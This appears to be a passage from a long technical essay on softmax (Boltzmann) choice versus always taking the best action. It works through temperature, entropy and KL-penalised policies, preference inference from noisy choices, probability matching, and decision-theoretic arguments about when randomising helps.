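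Pitis also shows that the agent's average return, meaning its total reward without any entropy bonus, never falls as β rises. The proof compares two agents with different values of β. The agent with the lower β gives entropy more weight, so its policy has at least as much entropy. The agent with the higher β also values entropy, but less, so it would choose a lower-entropy policy only if that policy had at least as high a return.

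This result holds for long sequences of choices if the agent discounts later rewards and includes the value of future entropy in its scores. Return here is calculated from the same reward that produced the scores, so if the scores come from a mistaken reward model, raising β is only guaranteed not to lower the return under that model.

Leaving future entropy out of the scores can cause a different problem, because the agent's scores and its later choices then depend on each other. Asadi and Littman built an example with two states and two actions in which, over a range of β, two sets of scores are each consistent with the choices they produce. At β = 16.55, a standard learning algorithm kept drifting between the two sets.

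Softmax has this shortfall, but its choice probabilities change gradually as the scores change. If no score moves by more than 0.01, then at β = 1 no action's probability changes by more than about 2% of its value. Under argmax, the same change can switch the agent from always sending A to always sending B. Epasto and colleagues prove that no rule with the same guarantee on shortfall can be less sensitive than softmax by more than a constant factor, where sensitivity is measured by these proportional changes.

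That property is valuable in data privacy, where one person's record should barely affect the outcome. It matters much less for an agent sending a single reply, because argmax switches abruptly only when two scores are nearly tied, and then either reply is almost as good as the other.

### Why no axiom fixes β

The formula depends only on the product of β and the score, so scores of 2, 1 and 0 at β = 1 give the same probabilities as scores of 200, 100 and 0 at β = 0.01. An agent's choices can reveal this product, but not β or the scores separately. Pitis writes that "no axiomatization determines β", and claims about the right temperature have no meaning until someone fixes the scale of the scores.

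The unit of an interval scale is arbitrary, and β has to change with it. If every reward is doubled, β must be halved to keep the sampling probabilities the same. Two agents that both sample at temperature 1 but use different reward models may therefore behave differently, even if the models rank every reply identically.

Once the scale is fixed, the agent can set β by deciding how much more likely a given score advantage should make a reply. If it wants a two-point advantage to make a reply ten times as likely, then β is log(10)/2, or about 1.15. If it later rescales the scores, the same judgement gives the new β. The choice axiom and the two derivations don't determine whether the advantage should make the reply ten or a hundred times as likely.

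A definite goal can narrow the choice of β, but it may require knowledge that the agent lacks. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues consider an agent that repeatedly chooses between two actions and wants to lose as little reward as possible while learning which is better. The agent has to raise β over time at a rate that depends on the gap between the actions' true average rewards, which it doesn't know in advance. If β rises too slowly, the agent keeps taking the worse action long after identifying which one is worse.

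If β rises too fast, a few unlucky early trials can make the agent abandon the better action for good. In their example, one action always gives a reward of 0.5, and the other gives 1 slightly more than half the time and 0 otherwise. If the second action gives 0 on its first few trials and β rises fast enough, there is a real chance that the agent never tries it again. Their schedule for avoiding both failures uses the gap between the actions' average rewards, which is part of what the agent is trying to learn.

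### Small probabilities and large menus

Softmax gives every action a positive weight, so it never rules any out. At β = 5 the agent sends C, its worst reply, about once in 22,000 messages. The average shortfall can therefore be low even if the agent occasionally makes a very bad choice, and the chance of at least one such choice grows with the number of decisions. Epasto and colleagues point out that softmax can't guarantee an action within a given distance of the best one. They also prove that no rule that is smooth in the same sense can guarantee this, because going from zero probability to any positive probability is an infinitely large proportional change.

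The number of poor actions matters as well as their scores. Suppose one reply scores 2 and all the others score 0. At β = 1 the good reply has a weight of 7.39 and each bad reply has a weight of 1, so eight bad replies together are more likely than the good one. With a thousand bad replies, the agent sends the good one less than 1% of the time. In terms of the noise, the good reply's score plus its single draw must exceed the largest of a thousand draws. A group of n equally good actions is as likely to be chosen as a single action scoring log(n)/β higher, which is 6.9 points for a thousand actions at β = 1.

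A lemma in *Universal Approximation with Softmax Attention* (2025) gives a β high enough to prevent this. The best action has a probability of at least 1 − ε if β is at least (log(n − 1) − log ε) divided by the gap between the best score and the second-best. To send the good reply 99% of the time, the agent needs a β of about 3.3 if there are eight bad replies and 5.8 if there are a thousand.

The logarithm keeps these numbers modest until the options include every possible text. With 10,000 candidate words per position, there are 10,000¹⁰⁰ strings of 100 words, nearly all of them gibberish. If one string scored 2 and the rest 0, the same formula would give a β of about 460. The logarithm of the number of strings is proportional to their length, so longer texts would need a higher β unless the gap in score grew too.

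### Weighting a reference policy

Developers who train language models avoid this problem by starting from a policy that already makes gibberish very unlikely. Let R(a) be the probability of a under this reference policy, usually the model as it was before the current round of training. The new probabilities are proportional to

R(a) × exp(β × s(a)).

This is still Luce's rule, with the reference probability as part of the weight. It maximises the average score minus a penalty for departing from the reference. The penalty is 1/β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(P(a)/R(a)) over the actions the new policy takes. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) proves this by the same steps as the entropy derivation. In that paper, as in many on language models, β is the size of the penalty, so it corresponds to the temperature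 1/β here.

If the reference gives every action the same probability, the formula reduces to ordinary softmax. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a KL penalty as part of most practical reinforcement learning methods for training policies. Training only approximates the ideal solution given by the formula.

The reference can outweigh the scores. Suppose the original model sends A, B and C with probabilities 0.05, 0.15 and 0.80. At β = 1, the new policy's probabilities are about 0.23, 0.26 and 0.51, so it still sends C, the worst reply, about half the time. At β = 5, it sends A 98% of the time. As β falls towards zero, the new policy approaches the original model rather than an even draw. The new policy gives an action positive probability only if the reference does, so full support is no longer guaranteed.

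When two replies have equal scores, training keeps the odds between them the same as in the original model. This can help with near-duplicates. Suppose the original model gives ten paraphrases of one answer 5% each and a distinct answer 50%. If all the replies score equally, each answer keeps its 50% after training, whereas ordinary softmax would give the paraphrases a combined 91%. The developer then relies on the original model having divided the probability sensibly.

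The β that a developer sets may also differ from the β that describes the finished model. *Potential emergence in LLM agents* (2026) analyses a training process in which the policy from each round becomes the reference for the next. Each round multiplies the weights by exp(β × score), so m rounds at β give the same policy as one round at m × β. In the example above, one round at β = 1 cuts C's probability from 0.80 to 0.51, and three rounds would cut it to 0.03.

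## Boltzmann rationality as a description and as a norm

The term "Boltzmann rationality" covers both the claim that people choose roughly by softmax and the claim that an agent ought to choose this way. Evidence for the first claim gives little support to the second, because people may choose by softmax only when they are rushed or careless. A system can also rely on the description while rejecting the norm. For example, an assistant could model its user as a softmax chooser, infer the user's scores from their choices, and then always take the action with the highest inferred score.

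### Inferring preferences from imperfect choices

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the attempt to work out an agent's reward function from its behaviour. A reward function assigns a number to each step the agent might take. IRL needs a behavioural model, which is an assumption about how a person's reward function leads to their actions. The simplest model is that people always take the best action. But if a user who prefers reply A sends reply B once by mistake, this model implies that B is at least as good as A. A system with a Boltzmann-rational model can treat one B among many As as an unlikely draw.

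Under this model, an observer can also learn from the user's mistakes. Suppose the user scores replies A, B and C at 2, 1 and 0, follows softmax at β = 1, and sees them two at a time. The user picks A over B 73% of the time, B over C 73% of the time, and A over C 88% of the time. An observer who knows β can take the logarithms of the odds and recover the score gaps of 1, 1 and 2. If the user followed argmax, all three figures would be 100%, and the observer would learn only the order, which is not enough to tell whether the user would prefer B for certain or a coin flip between A and C.

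Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, prove a general version of this for sequences of actions. If a person compares every possible stretch of behaviour and makes softmax errors, an observer with unlimited data can work out the reward for every step that can occur. If the person makes no errors, the observer can never work out the scale of the rewards, and in some environments can work out only their order and which of them are zero.

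This advantage depends on the errors having exactly the softmax form. Skalse and colleagues point out that an observer could not infer the sizes of the gaps from many other kinds of error. The observer also needs enough data to know each choice probability exactly, which no real observer has.

### When the model of the person is wrong

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask how far a person can depart from the assumed model before the system draws false conclusions. Their lenient standard requires the inferred reward function to have the same optimal policies as the true one, and their strict standard requires it to rank all policies in the same order.

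The Boltzmann model meets the lenient standard as long as the person has some chance of taking each action and is most likely to take the best one. Suppose the user is ε-greedy, sending A about 93% of the time and B and C about 3% each. A system that assumes softmax at β = 1 infers that A is 3.3 points better than either alternative and that B and C are equally good. Both inferences are wrong, but the system still sends A. The error would matter if A became unavailable and the system had to choose between B and C.

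On the strict standard, the only misspecification the model tolerates is a wrong β. If the system assumes β = 1 and the user's β is really 2, every inferred gap is twice its true size, but the ranking of policies stays the same. Skalse and Abate prove that the model of perfect choice tolerates no misspecification, even on the lenient standard.

Nearly all behavioural models, including the Boltzmann one, fail if the observer is wrong about how the user discounts the future. Suppose a user can have 10 points now or 24 next year, and counts next year's points at half their value. Waiting is then worth 12 points, so the user usually waits. An observer who knows that the immediate reward is 10, but assumes that the user counts next year's points at 90% of their value, would infer from the same choices that the later reward is only 13.3. An assistant that combined this estimate with the user's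 real discount would value waiting at 6.7 and take the 10 points now.

A mistaken model of how actions lead to outcomes causes the same kind of failure. Skalse and Abate note that their standards require an exact match. They expect that a nearly correct discount would give nearly correct conclusions, but they did not analyse that case.

### Time pressure and costly attention

The lenient standard requires people to take their best action most often, and whether they do depends on why they make mistakes. One possible cause is lack of time. In the model that Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues illustrate with QR codes, β rises with the time available, and an option's weight also depends on a fixed bias towards it, which may come from memory. With no time, the choice depends only on this bias.

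Suppose A is worth 2 and B is worth 1, and the person has a bias that adds 1 to B's exponent. In a hurry, at β = 0.5, the person picks B 62% of the time. With more time, at β = 2, they pick A 73% of the time. An observer who saw only the hurried choices and ignored the bias would infer that B is better.

Attention can also take effort. In *Rational Imprecision*, Steverson, Brandenburger and Glimcher (2016) model a person who would choose evenly at random by default and must spend a fixed amount of effort for each unit by which they reduce the entropy of their choice. The best trade-off between value and effort is a softmax policy whose β is 1 divided by that amount. The mathematics is the same as for average score plus entropy, but here the entropy term measures effort saved.

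The difficulty of making choices less random can vary with the menu. Steverson and colleagues give the example of packing for a trip, where it is harder to pick the right item from a drawer of similar clothes than to pack the only laptop. If the difficulty is the same for every menu, the choices satisfy IIA, but if it varies, they may not. The same behaviour follows from a theory of how the brain represents value, in which it divides each option's value by a number that depends on the whole menu and then adds noise. In one common version, the divisor is the sum of the values plus a constant. With a constant of 1, the divisor is 4 for replies A and B, and the odds of A over B are 1.28 to 1. Adding a reply worth 3 raises the divisor to 7 and lowers the odds to 1.15 to 1.

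Some evidence favours a model of this kind over plain softmax. Softmax implies that if someone picks A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, then they pick A over C at least as often as they make either of those choices. Steverson and colleagues cite a 2006 survey by Rieskamp, Busemeyer and Mellers, which found that people in many settings often violate this condition but rarely violate the weaker requirement that they pick A over C at least half the time. So an observer can usually trust the order of preferences implied by someone's most frequent choices, but should be more careful about inferring how much they prefer one option to another.

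Both accounts attribute randomness to a limitation, so neither gives an agent a reason to sample if it can pick its highest-scoring option without extra effort.

### Probability matching

In a typical probability-learning experiment, participants repeatedly guess which of two lights will come on. Suppose one light comes on 70% of the time, at random and regardless of what they guess. Someone who always guesses that light is right 70% of the time. Many people instead guess it about 70% of the time, which psychologists call probability matching. They are right about 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58).

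Matching is Luce's rule with each light's chance of coming on as its weight. Softmax can reproduce it for any one pair of frequencies, but no single β works for every pair. When the lights come on 70% and 30% of the time, the two guesses differ by 0.4 in their chance of being right, so a β of 2.1 gives the 70:30 split. A matcher would need a β of 2.7 if the frequencies were 90% and 10%, and 4.7 if they were 99% and 1%. An observer who estimated β from one task would therefore mispredict the matcher's behaviour in a task with different frequencies.

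Matching also becomes less common when people have a stronger incentive to choose well and more chance to learn how. In *A Re-Examination of Probability Matching and Rational Choice* (2002), Shanks, Tunney and McCarthy reported three experiments that combined large financial incentives, regular and meaningful feedback, and extensive training. In each experiment, a large proportion of participants adopted the optimal strategy, and all three factors contributed to this result. Much of the matching in other experiments may therefore reflect weak incentives or too little practice.

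Psychologists have several explanations for the matching that remains. *Probability matching in choice under uncertainty* attributes it to a quick intuition. People readily expect, say, the green light to come on in three of the next four rounds. They then use that figure to answer the harder question of how often they should guess green.

Gaissmaier and Schooler (2008), in *The smart potential behind probability matching*, concluded from two experiments that matchers follow different strategies. Some repeat a guess after it succeeds and switch after it fails. With two lights, this means always guessing whichever light came on last, so they guess the common light 70% of the time without randomising. In one of the experiments, the people who used this shortcut had low working memory capacity. Others looked for a pattern. They did badly when the sequence was random but were more likely to find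 a pattern when there was one. Anyone who found a pattern and predicted every light correctly would also guess the common light 70% of the time.

None of these explanations involves a graded preference for the rare light. The participants want to guess correctly, and guessing the rare light 30% of the time does not show how much they like it. An IRL system that assumed softmax would still identify the common light as the better guess, because matchers choose it most often. But it would misestimate how much the participants care about being right.

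### Randomising on purpose

Some people vary their answers deliberately. In *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, Agranov and Ortoleva (2015) gave 80 students at the University of California, Los Angeles, ten choices between lotteries. In one part of the experiment, each choice came up three times with other questions in between. In a later part, seven of the choices came up three times in a row, and the students knew this in advance. Each student was paid for only one round, which the computer picked at random from both parts, so varying their answers could not build up a portfolio of winnings.

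When the repetitions were far apart, 90% of the students changed their answer to at least one question, compared with 71% when the repetitions came in a row. Of the students who changed their answers when the repetitions came in a row, 79% said afterwards that they had done so deliberately, typically to hedge or diversify. Students could sometimes also pay one token, worth five cents, to have the computer flip a coin for them, and 29% did so at least once. In a follow-up with a single question and stakes ten times as high, half of the students varied their answers.

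Students changed their answers almost only on questions that Agranov and Ortoleva had designed to have no obvious winner, which is a problem for softmax. No student switched between 98 tokens for certain and 103 for certain, a gap of 5, but 39% switched between two lotteries whose expected values differed by 7.25. If people followed softmax on expected values, they would switch more often over the smaller gap. Differences in estimated utility didn't explain much of the variation either. If the effort of paying attention varies with the menu, that might explain the pattern, since comparing two fixed sums takes almost no effort.

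Researchers disagree about how common deliberate randomising is. In *Ranges of Randomization*, Agranov and Ortoleva (2023) gave people lists of questions in which one option stayed fixed and the other varied, and allowed them to randomise on each question. Most people randomised on most questions, over very wide ranges of values. But Adeney's experiment in *Motivating Mixtures*, designed to separate the main explanations for such mixing, found that ordinary stochastic choice accounted for most of it. A real taste for mixtures, or an inability to compare the options, accounted for only a small share. This agrees with the re-analysis and experiments of Alós-Ferrer and colleagues, in which most participants never paid for a coin flip.

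Even if only a minority of people randomise deliberately, preferences become harder to infer from choices. An observer who assumes softmax interprets a 50:50 split between two lotteries as a tie. If the person is hedging, the split shows that they like the mixture at least as much as either lottery alone, but they may still prefer one lottery to the other.

### Pitis's argument for softmax as a norm

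Pitis argues that, under certain conditions, an agent ought to choose by softmax. Anyone who argues for such a norm has to deal with a conflict with expected utility theory, which values a lottery at the weighted average of its prizes. If a softmax draw is just a lottery over replies, then at β = 1 the menu of A, B and C is worth 1.58, while a menu of only A is worth 2. Adding B and C would make the agent worse off, so it should be willing to give something up to have them removed.

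To avoid this result, Pitis distinguishes chance from choice. Chance is randomness that the world imposes on the agent, such as whether the recipient happens to be in a good mood. Choice is randomness in the agent's own selection. The theorem applies expected utility to chance and a different set of conditions to choice. It has these premises:

1. *Expected utility for chance.* The agent ranks fixed plans, and lotteries over fixed plans, by their expected utility. The outcome of a fixed plan can depend on luck, but the agent does no randomising of its own.
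2. *Dynamic consistency.* If two plans start with the same action, the agent prefers the one with the better expected continuation. Together with expected utility, this makes a plan's value equal to its immediate reward plus the discounted expected value of what follows. Pitis also assumes that this formula holds when what follows is another choice.
3. *Policy IIA and policy monotonicity.* The odds between two actions depend only on the difference in their scores, and the action with the higher score has the higher probability. As the derivation of the exponential showed, these conditions give softmax.
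4. *Value IIA and value monotonicity.* An action's probability depends only on how much value the menu would lose if that action were removed. Improving an option never lowers the value of the menu.

Value IIA produces the entropy bonus. Let f(p) be the value that a menu loses when the agent can no longer take an action that it chooses with probability p. Value IIA requires the same function f for every menu. A menu of A and B must have the same value whether we start with A and add B or start with B and add A, so

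s(A) + f(P(B)) = s(B) + f(P(A)).

With three actions, adding B before C must likewise give the same total as adding C before B. Pitis proves that only one function meets both requirements and the monotonicity condition:

f(p) = −log(1 − p)/β.

At β = 1, a menu with only reply A is worth 2. Adding B, which the agent then chooses 27% of the time, raises the menu's value by −log(0.73), or 0.31. Adding C, which the agent chooses 9% of the time, raises it by another 0.09. The total, 2.41, equals the average score plus the entropy divided by β.

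| Menu | Best score | Average score under softmax | Value with the entropy bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| A, B | 2.00 | 1.73 | 2.31 |
| A, B, C | 2.00 | 1.58 | 2.41 |

Pitis calls the bonus an "option premium", the value of being able to choose an action instead of having it imposed.

### Does the ability to choose have value of its own?

The conflict with expected utility disappears only if a draw by the agent is worth more than an identical draw by something else. A machine that picked A, B or C with the softmax probabilities and sent the result would give the recipient each reply as often as the agent does. Under Pitis's premises, the agent's draw is worth 2.41 and the machine's 1.58.

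Pitis justifies the difference on the grounds that an agent that makes its own draw can still deviate from it. But this ability has value only if the agent might use it. If the draw comes up C and the agent sends A instead, it gains 2 points. An agent that always corrects the draw in this way is following argmax, and one that never does gains nothing from being able to. At most, the argument shows that the agent should like its own draw at least as much as the machine's, but the theorem requires it to prefer its own by a specific amount.

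Flexibility has value when the agent may learn something before it acts. Suppose A is worth 2 for certain, and B will turn out to be worth 4 with probability 1/4 and 0 otherwise. B's expected score is 1, so an agent that has to commit now should take A and expect 2 points. An agent that can wait until it learns B's value gets 4 a quarter of the time and 2 otherwise, for an average of 2.5. Waiting is therefore worth half a point, and an argmax agent gets all of it by taking the best action after it learns B's value. If B were worth exactly 1 for certain, waiting would be worth nothing, yet at β = 1 the menu with the entropy bonus would still be worth 0.31 more than A alone, because the bonus depends on how the agent spreads its choices and not on what it could learn.

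The two coincide in one special case. Suppose the Gumbel noise in the earlier derivation of softmax is a real addition to each score, which the agent discovers just before acting. The expected value of the best total then equals the average score plus the entropy bonus, up to a constant. Pitis suggests that errors in repeatedly maximised value estimates might have roughly this distribution, but says that an exact argument would have to justify the noise and how it carries over from one decision to the next. In this special case, too, the agent follows argmax, and softmax only gives the probabilities of its choices before the additions are known.

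The premium leads to strange choices on large menus. The earlier menu had one reply that scores 2 and a thousand that score 0. With the entropy bonus at β = 1, this menu is worth log(7.39 + 1,000), or about 6.9. The agent would therefore choose it over a guaranteed reply scoring 6, although its average score from the menu would be about 0.015. A defender could reply that β = 1 is too low for a menu this large, but then the worth of having options depends on a parameter that the axioms leave open. The agent would still have to decide how many points of actual score to give up for a longer menu.

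Policy monotonicity needs as much scrutiny as Value IIA because it is stronger than it sounds. It requires better actions to have strictly higher probabilities, so B must be more likely than C even when A is available, and B must therefore have some chance of being chosen. Argmax gives both a probability of zero. When no actions tie, argmax satisfies Value IIA, and Pitis notes that strict policy monotonicity is what rules it out. A weaker condition, under which a worse action is never more likely than a better one, would allow argmax. Someone who doubts that an agent should ever take B when it could take A has no reason to accept the strict version, so the theorem can't be used to persuade them. Pitis describes the choice between softmax and maximisation as a design decision about whether the agent values its own ability to choose.

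### Where the theorem stops

The theorem requires at least three actions. With only two, policy IIA does not force the exponential form, as the earlier derivation showed, and Value IIA no longer determines a single way to value the menu. Developers often train reward models on people's choices between two answers. Softmax may be a natural model of those choices, but these axioms don't require it. When the possible actions form a continuum, such as the size of a donation, the designer also has to decide what counts as an even spread. A draw that is even over euros is uneven over percentages of the donor's income if the donors' incomes differ, and the softmax probabilities depend on which spread the designer chooses.

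The basic theorem also assumes that later rewards always count for less than immediate ones. Pitis examines what happens when some actions magnify later value, as an investment might. In one example, the agent repeatedly chooses between two actions. The safe action gives a reward of 10 and halves the value of everything afterwards, while the risky one gives a reward of -25 and doubles it. The best policy is to play safe every time, and its value is 20. Softmax gives the risky action some weight at every step, and if β is below about 0.38, the agent's value grows without limit. Adding a premise that the far future eventually stops mattering under every policy excludes such cases.

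Most importantly for the normative claim, Pitis accepts that the axioms "do not explain why choice itself is valuable", so the value of choice is a premise of the argument. The usual practical reasons for randomising, such as exploration, robustness and incomplete information about the situation, don't explain it either, because none of them determines the softmax form, the entropy bonus or β. An agent can therefore apply expected utility to every chance event, as the theorem requires, and still always choose the action with the highest score.

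## The argument that sampling never beats the best action

Pitis's axioms leave an agent free to take its highest-scoring action every time. Bayesian decision theory, in which an agent assigns probabilities to whatever it doesn't know and maximises expected utility, provides an older argument for a stronger conclusion, that the agent can never do better than this by drawing at random. *Why Be Random?* (Icard, 2019) and *On the normative status of mixed strategies* (Zollman, 2020) examine the argument's assumptions to see where it might fail.

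### An average cannot exceed its largest member

The argument has four premises.

1. *Probabilities.* The agent has a probability for every relevant state of the world.
2. *Averaging.* It values a random draw at the average of the options' expected utilities, weighted by their chances in the draw.
3. *Independence.* Neither the state of the world nor the worth of an outcome depends on whether the agent picked its act by a draw.
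4. *Free chance and memory.* Randomising costs nothing, and neither does remembering, so the agent can carry out any plan, however long.

If an agent draws each action a with probability P(a), and EU(a) is that action's expected utility, then the draw has expected utility Σ P(a) × EU(a). An average can't exceed its largest member, so the draw can at most match the best action, and it does so only if every action it might select is tied for best. Otherwise, the agent knowingly accepts a lower expected utility than the best action would give.

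Sampling doesn't beat the best action even when the agent is uncertain about the world. Suppose the agent can't tell whether the recipient of its message is in a good mood. A joke is worth 4 in a good mood and 0 in a bad one, while a serious reply is worth 1 in a good mood and 3 in a bad one. If the probability of a good mood is 0.6, the joke has an expected utility of 2.4 and the serious reply 1.8. A coin flip between them has an expected utility of 2.1, which is lower than the joke's. The agent may well be wrong about the mood, but the expected utilities already include that possibility.

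A defender of sampling therefore has to reject a premise or distrust the scores. Rejecting a premise may show only that some random draw beats every fixed choice. A defender of graded sampling must also argue that the draw's probabilities should follow the agent's scores.

### Missing probabilities and other ways of valuing a draw

An agent may have no sensible probabilities to work with. A footballer taking a penalty has a moment to guess which way the goalkeeper will dive, and the goalkeeper might anticipate any pattern in the kicker's reasoning. If the kicker chooses left or right with equal probability, the ball has an even chance of going the opposite way from the goalkeeper, whichever way the goalkeeper dives. Icard's first of two good reasons to randomise is that an agent with no time left to think should take the option that looks best, which is sometimes to choose at random. The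 physicist E. T. Jaynes held that more thought would always reveal a better method that does not use chance. Even if Jaynes was right, Icard's reason holds, because the kicker has no time for more thought.

This reason hardly applies to an agent that has already scored its replies at 2, 1 and 0. If it trusts those scores, A looks best to it. The kicker's equal chances of shooting left or right also don't reflect a graded preference, because they come from the symmetry between the two sides.

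Some theorists think that an agent with little evidence shouldn't have to settle on a single probability. Suppose the agent knows only that the chance of a good mood lies between 0.3 and 0.7. A rule called Γ-maximin ranks options by their lowest expected utility across this range, which is 1.2 for the joke and 1.6 for the serious reply. Sending the joke at random a third of the time and the serious reply otherwise has an expected utility of 2 whatever the chance of a good mood, so the rule ranks it above either reply alone.

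The one-third comes from the payoffs. At that share, a change in the recipient's mood raises the expected payoff through one reply as much as it lowers it through the other. If the range widened to between 0.1 and 0.9, the lowest values would become 0.4 and 1.2. Sampling in proportion to them would then send the joke 25% of the time instead of 43%, but the best draw would still send it a third of the time.

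Other theories reject the averaging premise directly. The philosopher Lara Buchak's theory lets an agent give the chances of better outcomes more or less weight than their probabilities. Zollman applies it to two gambles. The first pays −10 with probability 0.1 and 2 otherwise, and the second pays 10 with probability 0.1 and −2 otherwise. Zollman's agent likes risk and replaces the probability of getting at least a given payoff with its square root. It values the first gamble at about 1.4, the second at about 1.8, and the best mixture of the two, which takes the first gamble 52% of the time, at about 2.4. So the agent gives the higher probability to the gamble it likes less, which is the reverse of sampling by strength of preference.

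Zollman's main objection to such theories is that the agent can regret the result of the draw. An agent that randomises only between tied options has no reason for regret. But if the Γ-maximin agent draws the joke, it has an option it values at 1.2, after giving up a draw worth 2 and a serious reply worth 1.6. It would rather draw again, or never learn the result. A defender could answer that the agent should judge the policy and then stick to the outcome, but the agent then has to send a reply even though, by its own current valuation, it could do better.

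### Opponents who can predict the agent

The independence premise fails when someone else can respond to the way the agent chooses. In rock-paper-scissors, a player whose opponent learns their strategy in advance does best to play each move with probability one third. The same happens in Death in Damascus, a philosophical example in which a traveller must go to Aleppo or Damascus, and an oracle predicts her choice and sends Death to meet her there. If the oracle can foresee that she will flip a coin but not how it will land, flipping raises her chance of survival from zero to one half.

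Opponents without supernatural powers can have a similar advantage. Zollman describes how the professional poker player Annie Duke faced Erik Seidel, who knew her game well and adapted to each change in it faster than she could. She switched to a strategy that limited her greatest possible loss, and won. An agent that guards against the worst of several possible reward functions in effect treats its uncertainty as such an opponent.

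A simplified poker game that Richard Bellman and David Blackwell analysed in 1949, and that Zollman works through, shows that the right chances in these games need not follow the player's scores. Two players put in $1 each. The responder's card lies face up and shows 0.8. The bettor's card is hidden and is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1. The bettor can bet $2 or check (bet nothing). The responder can match a bet or fold, and unless the responder folds, the higher card wins. The bettor should always bet with a winning card and bluff one time in eight with a losing one. At that rate, the responder does equally well by matching or folding.

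When both play this way, bluffing and checking are worth the same to a bettor with a losing card. A rule that turns equal scores into equal chances would therefore have the bettor bluff half the time. A responder who noticed could match every bet, raising the bettor's average loss from 40 cents to a dollar a hand. The one-in-eight figure comes from the responder's incentives, which can't be worked out from the bettor's own scores for the two actions.

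Bellman and Blackwell pointed out that the bettor doesn't need a coin either. The bettor can bluff whenever the hidden card is below 0.1, which is true of exactly one losing card in eight. This rule leaves nothing to chance once the cards are dealt, and it protects the bettor just as well. Zollman concludes that the benefit comes from being unpredictable to others, and that an agent gains nothing from being uncertain about its own act. The traveller would be just as happy to go to Aleppo for certain if she could keep the oracle from predicting it.

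Someone whose interests differ from an agent's can also distort the evidence the agent relies on. *In Defense of Randomization* (Bonassi, Nishimura and Stern) describes a decision-maker who judges a drug from the results of one of two patients. A researcher picks the patient and prefers one who is easy to reach, but in the example such patients give weaker evidence about the drug. The verdict is right 72.5% of the time if the researcher picks the patient and 75% if the patient is picked at random. A correct verdict is worth 1 and a wrong one −2, so random selection raises the expected utility from 0.175 to 0.25.

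The decision-maker could get the same 0.25 by naming a patient in advance, without a draw. Bonassi and colleagues reply that a public agency needs one known rule for all researchers, and that it is hard to think of another general rule that no researcher could exploit. Even so, the lottery they recommend gives each patient the same chance, which keeps the researcher's preferences out of the selection. Proportional sampling would make the selection depend on somebody's preferences.

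### Avoiding regret

The independence premise also fails if people feel differently about an outcome when chance selected it. In Shao (2025), *Random Decisions as Rational Decisions*, this is the main reason for flipping coins. Shao argues that people who leave a choice to chance feel less responsible for a bad result and so regret it less.

In one of Shao's examples, a diner vaguely remembers two restaurants. Dinner is worth 10 at the better one and 5 at the other, and the diner is 51% sure that A is better. Ignoring regret, the expected utility is 7.55 for A, 7.45 for B, and 7.5 for flipping a fair coin. The diner should flip the coin if doing so reduces expected regret by more than 0.05 compared with choosing A, and is at least as good as choosing B once regret is included. At 60% confidence, the gap between A and the coin grows to 0.5, so flipping the coin would have to reduce expected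 regret by more than 0.5 to be better than A.

The averaging argument still holds in this example. When regret counts, flipping the coin is a third option with its own consequences, and the diner takes the best of the three. Zollman makes the same point about people who enjoy the suspense of a coin flip, arguing that if the flip changes what the outcomes are worth, it no longer simply mixes the original options.

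The diner also has no reason to match the chances to the scores, because the benefit comes from feeling that luck decided. If a lottery that picks A nine times in ten gives as much relief as a fair coin, it is better than the coin, with a value of 7.54 compared with 7.5 before counting regret. The diner should give A the highest chance that preserves the relief.

The amount of relief varies from person to person. Shao accepts that someone who picks the likelier restaurant has made the best choice on the evidence and may see nothing to regret. A footnote adds that the effect may disappear for people who flip the coin out of a strong desire to maximise utility, which is awkward for a defence based on expected utility.

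### Limited memory

Icard's second reason to randomise applies even to an agent with reliable probabilities and unlimited time to plan. It comes from limits on memory. (Limits on computing time seem less promising. Icard reports that most complexity theorists expect a computer that can solve a problem quickly with random numbers to be able to solve it quickly without them.)

An agent with perfect memory can replace all its later coin flips with a single random draw at the start from complete plans that leave nothing further to chance. This result from game theory, known as Kuhn's theorem, extends the averaging argument from single acts to long plans, because the best plan in the draw is at least as good as the draw itself. Main and Randour (2022) emphasise in *Different Strokes in Randomised Strategies* that the theorem relies on unlimited memory. They find that different ways of randomising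 are no longer interchangeable when memory is finite.

Icard illustrates the failure with a result that Hellman and Cover published in the early 1970s. An agent watches repeated flips of a coin and keeps guessing which of two equally likely types it is. Type 1 lands heads 99% of the time and type 2 lands heads 90% of the time. The agent has only two memory states, one for each guess. Its best strategy without randomizing is to start by guessing type 1 and switch to type 2 for good when it first sees tails. After 25 flips the agent is right about 85% of the time. But even a type 1 coin eventually lands tails, so the agent's accuracy falls to 68% after 100 flips and 57% after 200, and by 500 it is close to chance.

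A randomised agent also switches to type 2 when it sees tails, but each time it then sees heads, it has about a 3% chance of switching back. It is right about 80% of the time after 25 flips and settles at about 77%. The averaging argument fails here because every deterministic agent with two memory states ends up close to chance in the long run, so no lottery over them can match the randomised agent.

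However, the randomised agent samples only when it updates its memory. In each memory state it always announces the same guess, the more probable one given what it remembers. If it instead sampled its guess in proportion to the two probabilities, about 77 to 23, its accuracy would fall below 65%. The example therefore supports combining random memory updates with argmax selection of the guess.

Acting at random does help in Icard's stop-sign example. A driver passes 35 stop signs at empty junctions. A police officer is watching each sign with probability 0.1, and a ticket costs 20. Stopping K times costs 1.1^K in wear on the car, so each extra stop adds more than the last. For a single sign, stopping costs 1.1 and skipping costs 2 on average, so the driver should stop. Over the whole journey, the best plan is to skip exactly three signs. A driver who can't remember earlier signs can't follow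 that plan, but does better by skipping about one sign in ten at random than by always stopping.

| Policy | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Skip every sign | 70.0 |
| Softmax at β = 1 on the costs of a single sign | 31.3 |
| Stop at every sign | 28.1 |
| Skip each sign with probability 0.1 | 27.4 |
| Skip exactly three signs (needs memory) | 27.1 |

The gain from randomising is modest, and it depends on choosing the right probability. With softmax at β = 1, the driver would skip 29% of the signs, which is worse than always stopping. A higher β could lower this to 10%, but the driver would first have to work out the 10% from the whole journey, then choose β to match.

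Forgetting creates a need for randomness only if the agent is what game theorists call absentminded, meaning that it can face the same decision more than once without being able to tell the occasions apart. According to *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026), an agent that is never absentminded always has an optimal strategy without randomness. If the stop signs were numbered, the driver could skip signs 1 to 3 and stop at the rest without flipping a coin or remembering the signs already passed.

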